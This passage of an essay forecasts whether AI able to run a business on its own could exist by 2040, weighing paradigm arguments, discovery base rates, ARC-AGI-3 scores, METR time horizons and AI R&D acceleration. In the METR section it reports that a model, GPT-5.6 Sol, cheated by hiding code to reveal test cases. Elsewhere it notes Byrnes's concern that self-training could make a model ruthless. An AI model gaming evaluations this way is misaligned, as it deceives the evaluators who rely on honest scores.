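Erdil thinks the last condition may well hold. In his view, rapid progress needs more data and chips as well as more research, and only an economy that AI has already begun to transform can supply enough of them. If so, hospitals and law firms that are slow to adopt AI would also slow its development, because it would have fewer chances to learn their work. Patel and Han's finding about training data counts against this, but only for the first phase of training. The 2040 date depends less on how fast companies reorganise than on whether AI can learn to run a business from simulations and written records or needs years of practice in real ones.

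## The case that a new kind of AI has to be invented first

Some researchers doubt that today's kind of AI could learn to run a business, even with years of practice in real ones. The leading systems are large language models, which get most of their ability from learning to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. These researchers expect the models to keep improving, but they think a goal engine needs a different way of learning that nobody has invented yet. Someone could invent it in 2028 or in 2060, so this view doesn't imply that a goal engine is far off.

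### Byrnes on learning that lasts

In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, argues that AI can't write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He expects that language models will never manage this, whatever their developers add to them. If people were like current AI, he writes, they could do parts of the job, but angels would have to keep stepping in to assign tasks and hold the project together.

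Byrnes's argument depends on where a language model stores knowledge. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, hold what it learned from its training data and normally stay fixed after release. Its context window holds the text it is working on, including its own notes. In Shapira's February 2026 interview *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, Byrnes said that a model might come up with a new mathematical concept, but he doubted that it could explore the concept for months and build a field on it while the concept existed only in the context window. People can do this because learning changes their brains.

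Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. Humanity started out in much the same position and went on to invent science and build a $100 trillion economy. He thinks the models would not build up knowledge as humans did.

AI companies also train models by trial and error on verifiable tasks, but Byrnes thinks this adds little. He cites a paper that found that a model's first answer after such training was usually one the earlier version would have reached within a thousand tries. Picking one answer out of a thousand takes about ten bits of information, while he thinks text prediction provides hundreds or thousands. He admits that papers from outside the companies may not reflect their latest methods. But ten bits can matter a great deal. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of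 a ten-step job will practically never finish it, whereas a model that gets each step right the first time always will.

Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that a better method exists. The cortex, its outer layer, repeats a similar unit about 100 million times, and the instructions for the whole brain fit into a fairly small genome. Humans learned farming, physics and business without any change to this design. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that researchers have yet to find. A commenter on his post replied that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, but that making the models good still took many years of work.

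Byrnes expects the next kind of AI "probably 5 to 25 years" from June 2025, or between 2030 and 2050, and adds that nobody really knows. If "probably" means an 80% chance spread evenly over that range, and the other 20% is split equally between earlier and later dates, there is about a 50% chance that someone finds the idea by mid-2040. If developing it then takes two years, the chance of a finished system by mid-2040 falls to 42%.

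Byrnes has also made predictions that would count against him if they failed. He guesses that if he spent a year inventing a complicated programming language and kept it off the internet, a language model would be worse at using it than he was. He also expects a model to do badly if it has a month to learn to control an oddly shaped robot with a joystick and can't retrain its weights. Artificial Analysis's humanoid test, in which a model may keep only notes and code from its practice, is fairly close to the robot example. He conceded in the interview that he would not have guessed how much language models can already do.

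### Benson-Tilsen and LeCun

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks AI cannot form ideas of its own. *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate he took part in, uses the example of a chair. Children learn to think about chairs largely by themselves and learn the word afterwards, while chatbots and image generators start from what people have already said and drawn. On this view, a model could know every existing idea and still be unable to come up with a new one.

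Benson-Tilsen expects this to take a long time. Another participant in the debate admitted that their forecast tended to follow whoever they had last spoken to, and that after talking to Benson-Tilsen their median for superintelligence was decades away. Even a median of 2045, twenty years after the debate, would imply a probability of about 40% by 2040 if the chance were the same every year.

In November 2025, Doom Debates released a debate in which Benson-Tilsen and Shapira looked for the least impressive task that AI would still be unable to do two years later. One proposal was to prove Cantor's theorem from scratch. The theorem states that any set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members. The proof starts by supposing that every member could be paired with a different subset, with no subsets left over. The members that don't belong to their own paired subsets form a subset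 too, so some member would have to be paired with it. That member would belong to it if and only if it didn't, so no such pairing can exist.

Georg Cantor's proof is short, but he had to invent the way of thinking behind it. A fair test of whether AI could do the same would need a model trained on no text that contains the theorem or anything derived from it, which rules out most modern mathematics. AI's recent successes in mathematics don't settle the question, because the models were trained on Cantor's proof and work built on it.

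Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), thinks AI needs learned models of the world to predict what its actions will do. Scott Alexander reports in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that LeCun thinks the first AGI may well come from deep learning, but not from language models. If so, most of today's methods would still apply, and the missing advance would be about as large as the one that produced language models. A language model that worked out the rules of an environment it had never seen would be evidence against his view.

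### A fast rise after the discovery

Byrnes expects superintelligence to follow very soon after the discovery. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he thinks researchers will need between zero and 30 person-years of further work, compared with the millions that the *AI 2027* scenario assumes. That work would take two years at most. He also guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a system of human ability, in which case a shortage of data centres would not delay it.

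If he is right, there will be little warning. In the interview he compared language models to aeroplanes and the next kind of AI to a rocket. A better heat shield is essential to a rocket but does nothing for an aeroplane, so someone who watches only aeroplanes would not notice the progress. Similarly, forecasters could not tell from steady improvement in language models how close the missing idea was.

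The commenter who pointed to the simple core of language models expects smoother progress. The first version of a new method would probably be inefficient, and companies would combine it with language models to make it useful sooner. Even in Go, where a program learned from scratch by playing itself, the commenter estimates that going from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best human took 30 to 300 times more computing power. This smoother path is more convincing than Byrnes's two-year estimate, because new AI methods have rarely worked well at first. But a few extra years would affect whether the engine exists by 2040 only if the discovery came in the mid-2030s or later.

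### How to forecast a discovery

Nobody can predict when a new idea will arrive by extrapolating a trend, so forecasters look at how often new ideas have come along in the past. Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, lists the advances that led to today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024.

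He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a wait will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If t years have passed since the last advance of a given size, the chance of another within the next r years is r / (t + r). Alexander uses the rule for advances as big as the transformer and deep learning. The bottom row applies it to an older advance.

| Size of the missing idea | Last one | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | Chance by 2040 |
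|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 2017 | 2029 | 2035 | 61% |
| Deep learning | 2010 | 2031 | 2042 | 47% |
| Networks with several layers | 1967 | 2046 | 2085 | 19% |

LeCun's view fits the top row. Benson-Tilsen's may belong further down, because a system that forms its own ideas could differ more from today's AI.

A discovery also takes time to become a product. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Another five-year delay would lower the chances by 2040 to 50% for an idea as big as the transformer and 36% for one as big as deep learning. Alexander expects a shorter delay, because companies spent most of those five years building up computing power that they now have.

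The rule is crude. In 2009, 42 years after networks with several layers appeared, it would have predicted the next comparable advance in 2051, but deep learning arrived in 2010. Other methods give very different answers. The gaps between the advances on Alexander's list average about 14 years, which implies a 63% chance of another by 2040 if advances come at random. Since 2010 the average gap has been under five years, which implies a 95% chance. Both estimates count small advances as well as big ones, and Alexander chose the list knowing which ideas had worked.

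The next big advance might also not be the one a goal engine needs. If a goal engine needs two ideas as big as the transformer, and researchers look for both at once, the chance of having both by 2040 is 37%, compared with 61% for one. Alexander thinks the rule is more likely to give dates that are too late than too early, because far more people work on AI now and AI itself will soon help. He also expects companies to try the alternatives they already know about as soon as language models stop improving. That would save time only if one of those alternatives can lead to a goal engine.

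These base rates show that doubts about language models lower the chance of a goal engine by 2040 less than people might expect, although the rates can't identify a particular year. Someone who thinks language models are as likely as not to be enough, and who gives a goal engine by 2040 a 90% chance if they are and a 50% chance if they aren't, should put the overall chance at 70%.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

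The best-known test of how AI handles unfamiliar tasks is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The score compares how many actions an AI needs on each level with how many people need when they first play it. A score of 100% means the AI finished every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

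| When | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, keeping only the notes it chose to keep | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its earlier reasoning | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, keeping its earlier reasoning | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and the December score from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. It was learning a model of an unfamiliar world, which is the ability LeCun finds missing, although a grid of coloured cells is much simpler than a kitchen.

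Constantin (2026) objects in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the near-perfect result depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Harnesses clearly affect scores. Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 95%, without changing its weights, with a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program and check them against what happens. However, they did so only on public games, which anyone can study beforehand. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the gain came from letting the same model keep its reasoning and compress its history.

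Constantin's objection is fair when comparing models, but it doesn't support the claim that a new kind of AI has to be invented first. A goal engine can include a harness, so if programmers can close a gap with better memory software, closing it doesn't require a new way of learning.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives more direct evidence against Byrnes. Frieder's system ran an open-source language model on one graphics card for nine hours without internet access. It tested guesses about a game's rules a few actions at a time, then saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard without training any of its weights on the test games. So notes were enough to learn a new game, at least when the rules were simple enough to write down.

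Ordinary video games are weaker evidence. Erdil cited a model stuck in a cave in a Pokémon game as an example of how AI fails at practical tasks. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of that game. But players have published complete guides to it, so much of the solution may have been in the model's training data. A newly released game would be a better test.

### How many examples AI needs

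Byrnes also complains that language models learn inefficiently, because they need about ten thousand human lifetimes of training data. Astra's results don't contradict this, because a model can need a vast amount of text to acquire its general abilities and then use them to learn a new game in fewer moves than a person.

A company that wants a goal engine has to pay for the general training only once. After that, the system's speed at learning each new trade matters most, and on small, well-defined problems AI now learns as quickly as people. Byrnes's objection still matters in fields with little written material, where general training helps less. He points out that companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialised training data and practice tasks, much of it for coding, and warns against assuming that AI will become as good at everything else.

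### Learning on the job for months

People are still better than AI at continual learning, according to the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?*. Most language models begin each conversation with no memory of the last one unless extra software supplies it. Until autumn 2026, Patel expected superintelligence to arrive late because of this weakness.

There is little direct evidence on how fast the gap is closing. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, complained in a 2026 talk that researchers often discuss how smart AI agents are but rarely how much they learn. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning, but each game has few rules, and a player needs them only until the game ends. A founder who learns in March why customers leave has to use that lesson in June to understand why a new product failed, and then build on both lessons. No test has yet run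 long enough to check Byrnes's main claim, that notes can't support many layers of new ideas.

As a workaround, Shapira suggested in the interview that a separate process could watch the AI, take notes and start a new training run every few days. Byrnes replied that something has to decide which lessons to train into the model, and in a new field there are no human examples to copy. He expects the model to become more and more ruthless if the process keeps whatever leads to good results, and to get worse as its mistakes build up if there is no such check.

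He doesn't think the workaround would succeed. But if it did, it would produce a system that learned from the consequences of its actions and kept getting better at achieving results. That system would be a goal engine, however ruthless it was, and people would have built it without having to replace language models.

### Whether AI could find the missing idea

Byrnes expects language models to help with the search only as ordinary research tools, the way search engines and programming software already do. He adds that he wouldn't much mind being wrong, because he cares mainly about what happens after the discovery. But whether he is wrong makes a large difference to a forecast of the date.

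Suppose human researchers would need another 20 years, until 2046, to find the idea. If AI triples the speed of the search from 2030, the remaining 16 years of work take just over five, and the discovery comes in 2035. If AI triples the speed of only the routine half of the work, the remaining time shrinks by a third, and the discovery comes around 2041. Byrnes has reason to expect the smaller gain, since he thinks language models are worst at inventing new concepts.

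Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, to explain why nobody had found the core of intelligence despite the rewards. The conjecture was still unproved when he wrote in 2025, despite a $1 million prize, which shows that a valuable idea can elude people for generations. But according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had long defeated people. A mathematician can check a proof step by step, however, while a promising new learning method may need years of development before it beats the language models already on sale.

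## Whether the trend towards longer tasks can be extended

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. Unlike discoveries, it has followed a steady enough trend for forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, to extrapolate. Even if it grew at a fraction of its recent pace, it would reach tasks that take a person ten years well before 2040. But METR's tasks are mostly software problems that a program can grade, and a goal engine also has to do work that can't be graded automatically.

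### How METR measures a time horizon

For most of 2026, METR used a set of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, it counts as a four-hour task. For tasks without a reliable human time, METR uses estimates.

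An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives a formula for the chance p of completing a task of length t, which simplifies to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h was about 12 hours and β roughly 0.6, so its 80% horizon was a little over an hour. The same curve gives it a 33% chance on a 40-hour task. The curve also implies a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but METR doesn't report horizons at that level because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

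The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long AI spends on it. AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every task. An AI founder with the same pattern would often gain nothing by retrying a task it had failed.

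### From seven months to under four

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the tasks and found faster recent growth.

| Period | Old tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days (using old results for the earliest models) |
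| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The choice of tasks alone therefore changed the recent doubling time by about a fifth. METR revised the tasks again in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon was then doubling about every 3.6 months.

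| Model | 50% horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11, 71 or over 270 hours | Depends on how METR counts cheating |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | METR only estimated most of the human times |

The ranges widen because the test has too few long tasks to measure the more capable models precisely. None of the 228 tasks took a person more than 30 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The November version added much longer tasks, but most of their human times are also estimates.

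GPT-5.6 Sol has three horizon figures because it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, METR (2026) caught it hiding code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, its horizon was 11 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with those attempts excluded and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of the three figures reliable.

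Progress has also outpaced an expert forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half her median within weeks, as she admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By November GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about 40 hours.

### The pace that 2040 requires

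The time needed to reach a longer horizon is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings:

years needed = doubling time in years × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

Ten working years, or 20,000 hours, is a plausible target, since building a company that lasts can take a founder that long. The table's first row starts from 16 hours, the most that METR's older tasks could measure reliably, and the second from GPT-6 Astra's working week. Both count from November 2026.

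| Present horizon | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each | Slowest pace that arrives by the end of 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 10.3 | 3.1 years | 6.0 years | 15 months each |
| 40 hours | 9.0 | 2.7 years | 5.2 years | 17 months each |

Starting from 40 hours, the horizon would reach ten working years in mid-2029 at the recent pace, or in early 2032 at the older one. It would still get there by 2040 if progress were almost five times slower than it is now. Extending the target to a hundred working years would take another 3.3 doublings, which would add only one year at the recent pace and two at the older one.

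The result is more sensitive to a change in the pace. In the next table, the first doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later doubling is longer or shorter than the one before by a fixed percentage.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Ten working years reached in |
|---|---|
| 10% shorter | Autumn 2028 |
| The same | Mid-2029 |
| 10% longer | Late 2030 |
| 25% longer | Summer 2034 |
| 43% longer | 2043 |

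The bottom row shows the slowdown that Erdil once thought most plausible for AI revenue. The arrival date moves past 2040 once each doubling takes about 37% longer than the last. At that rate, the ninth doubling would take about twelve times as long as the first. METR's data shows no such slowdown. Doublings have become shorter since 2019 and may shorten further if AI speeds up AI research.

### Errors in the level and errors in the pace

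Most criticisms of METR's figures concern the level of the horizon and have little effect on the date. METR itself found that other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. When it left out tasks with public solutions, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 12 hours to about seven. Even the largest disagreement, the 24-fold range for GPT-5.6 Sol, equals only 4.6 doublings, or about 16 months at the recent pace.

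The times people take to complete tasks are the noisiest part of the data. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in these times and for people who tried a task and failed. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every recalculation. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had used stronger professionals on harder tasks, which would distort the doubling time as well.

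In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. GPT-4 started near the bottom of that range, at just under four minutes, so some of the growth since 2023 was easy. This is a reason to distrust trends that begin with GPT-4, but it doesn't undermine the growth from one hour to a working week, because difficulty rose steadily with length above 30 minutes.

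### What horizon a goal engine would need

Ten working years could be too high a target. A founder spends much of that time on jobs that other people could do separately, such as keeping accounts or fixing a website, and by METR's definition those are short tasks. The part that can't be split up is deciding what the company should do next given everything that has happened so far, and nobody knows how many hours that takes.

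The target could also be meaningless. If AI can't keep learning for months, as Byrnes argues, it might manage every task of up to a few weeks and then stop improving, regardless of the earlier trend. METR could not settle this in time with its original method, which times professionals on each task. They would have to start a ten-year task by the end of 2029 to finish before 2040.

METR also warns that its horizons are for software tasks. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A skill with a horizon a thousand times shorter than software's is about ten doublings behind. It would start from about two and a half minutes instead of 40 hours, and would reach ten working years in 2032 at the recent pace or in late 2037 at the older one. Even a gap that large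 is compatible with a goal engine by 2040, provided the weaker skills improve as fast as software has.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics shows how far AI can go when it can check its own work. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It disproved an 80-year-old conjecture, according to OpenAI's *Milestone* page. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

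The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

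These results can't be plotted on METR's chart, because no human had proved the Riemann hypothesis and so there is no human completion time for it. Claude's proof is strong evidence that AI can keep a huge piece of work coherent, which Besiroglu listed among the abilities still missing in 2025. But Lean could reject a faulty step at once, while a company designing a product has no equivalent way to find out immediately that nobody will want it.

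### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on paid freelance work. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page reports that they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. Human evaluators compare the AI's result with the one a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

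The best score on the index of freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 16% in the eight months to summer 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours, according to Scale AI. In February, Opus 4.6 already succeeded about half the time on METR's software tasks of that length. Much of the difference may arise because the freelance projects involve 3D models, drawings and video, which language models handle less well than code. The index therefore doesn't measure judgement separately from the ability to work with these formats.

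For 2040, the rise in the score matters more than its low level. The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, grew more than sevenfold in those eight months. If they kept growing at that rate, AI would match professionals on half the projects by early 2027. Two scores are a weak basis for a trend, but they show that rapid progress isn't confined to work that a program can grade.

A high score would still not show that an AI is a goal engine. Each project comes with a clear brief, a price and an agreed product, so somebody else has already decided what is worth making. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) make a similar objection to this index and two like it. They expect progress on all three to track real usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could do a whole job.

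### What happened when programmers used AI

METR's trials of working programmers are the best-known evidence that test scores can mislead. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on their own tasks, which were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. They took about 20% longer with AI. The developers knew their projects well, whereas METR's time horizons compare AI with people who are new to a task. An AI that can match a newcomer may still slow down someone who knows the project.

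A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. Returning developers now finished about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, but both ranges of uncertainty included a slowdown. METR (2026) considers these results unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. Those who refused are probably the ones AI helps most, so the true gain is likely larger.

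The choice of tasks had a similar effect. A participant in the first trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they hadn't submitted large, open-ended projects, though AI might have helped more with those. The trials therefore give little information about open-ended work.

Surveying people is no substitute. AI users surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The first date falls within the trial that found a slowdown. METR's staff, who know about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

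The trials are a good reason to distrust productivity claims based on test scores. They are weaker evidence about a goal engine, because they measure how much AI helps a person, and a goal engine has to work on its own.

### Whether the gap is growing

METR's November report provides evidence on the growing gap that Kapoor and colleagues see between verifiable and open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new AI tests for its own research. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

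Even so, models had improved. A year earlier, METR had rated every model's designs "clearly below the bar", but Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time for the improvement.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) provides better data on the pace by estimating how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without human help. The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Programs can test much of that code, so ease of checking doesn't fully explain the difference. Knowledge of a large existing system probably matters too.

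EconoTimes also gives success rates by task length for March and October. Fitting METR's curve to the middle of each range of lengths turns them into time horizons for real work:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
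| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, AI's time horizon is far shorter on real research tasks than on METR's software tasks, but it is growing nearly as fast. It doubles every five months on research tasks and every 3.6 months on software tasks, so the ratio between the two horizons would only roughly double in a year. If the research trend continues, the horizon on those tasks would reach ten working years in spring 2032. At 80% success, the same calculation gives about 2052.

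The writer Ramez Naam emphasises the 80% figures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that estimates derived from METR's chart are 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times that inside Google. Faisal gives Naam's figures for real work as 16 minutes for OpenAI, which matches the table, and about nine minutes for Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

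Naam is right that a forecast based on METR's chart overstates what AI can reliably do at work today. The slow growth of the 80% horizon is much less certain. If October's success rate on 4–8 hour tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes and its doubling time would be six months. The forecast date would then move from about 2052 to 2034. The forecast is too sensitive to small changes in the success rate to show that 2040 is too early.

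Real work also includes tasks that nobody could complete as written. If those make up a tenth of the total, an AI has to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so the 80% horizon can stay short while the AI improves. Researchers may also have given their agents harder work as the agents got better, which would make both horizons grow more slowly than the agents' actual ability.

A founder doesn't need to get every task right the first time, because many mistakes are easy to fix once somebody notices them. A goal engine that noticed its own failures could manage with a success rate closer to 50% than to 99%. So far, people still catch many of the failures. Over the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of its agents' successful 4–8 hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

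### A result that would settle it

Measuring the doubling time on a set of messy jobs that stayed the same from year to year would settle the dispute. OpenAI's data can't guarantee that consistency. People who weren't told whether an AI or a professional had done the work would judge the results, in some cases months later. Another record on a test that a program can mark would not settle the dispute, since both sides expect more such records.

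To grow from 2 hours 13 minutes to ten working years by the end of 2039, the horizon would have to double about 13 times, once every 12 months. At that pace, AI would complete ten-hour jobs half the time by the end of 2028. At the pace OpenAI's figures imply, it would complete 80-hour jobs half the time by then. If the horizon were still below ten hours while software horizons kept growing, that would support Kapoor and colleagues and put 2040 in doubt. A horizon near 80 hours would show that the gap doesn't prevent rapid progress.

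Even if AI could complete 80-hour jobs, it would remain unclear whether it could build on its own experience for a year or more. A two-year contest between AI and experienced founders could test this, and could finish by the end of 2028. If AI, without human help, built companies that earned as much as the founders' companies, the sceptics would have little left to dispute.

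## Whether AI that does AI research will speed up progress

Forecasts of a goal engine before 2030 assume that AI will improve AI faster and faster. AI could help researchers a great deal without causing that acceleration, because every improvement they find leaves fewer easy ones. The acceleration depends on AI adding research effort faster than new ideas become harder to find.

### When the feedback accelerates

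Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much a company can achieve with a given amount of computing power, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. A simple model is:

growth rate of S ∝ R^a × S^(−b)

The exponent a measures how much the growth rate rises with effort. If a is 0.5, four times the effort doubles that rate. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5, software that is four times better improves at half the rate for the same effort.

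As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as a company can hire staff and buy chips. Once AI does the research, better software also provides more and better researchers. If R grows in proportion to S, the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(a − b), so progress accelerates when a is greater than b and slows when a is less than b.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assumes software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, where computing power means what researchers use for experiments, as Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. This gives *a* = 0.55 if computing power stays the same and only labour grows. In this table, the first doubling of *S* takes six months, and only *b* varies.

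| b | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 13% shorter | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 0.55 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.75 | 15% longer | 21 months | 10.1 years |

(In the AI Futures Model, b stood for the ratio between one doubling and the next. Here that ratio is 2^(b − a).)

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. Counting from December 2026, the accelerating case reaches that point in late 2029 and the slowing case in early 2037. So a slowing loop alone would not delay a goal engine past 2040 unless the engine requires much more than a thousandfold improvement, and nobody knows how much it requires.

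With b at 0.35, the formula also implies infinitely many doublings in less than four years. No real process can do that, so a company would eventually run out of chips, data or possible improvements, though the formula doesn't predict when.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether AI is already speeding up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

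METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

The public part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that puts models' results on many benchmarks onto one scale. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate is based partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and no other change of pace.

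The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz says the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that they include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up. Cotra took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full report.

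Outsiders can examine the benchmark trend but have to trust METR about its cause. Publishing the rest of the evidence might not end the argument, because METR admits that much of it has several plausible interpretations.

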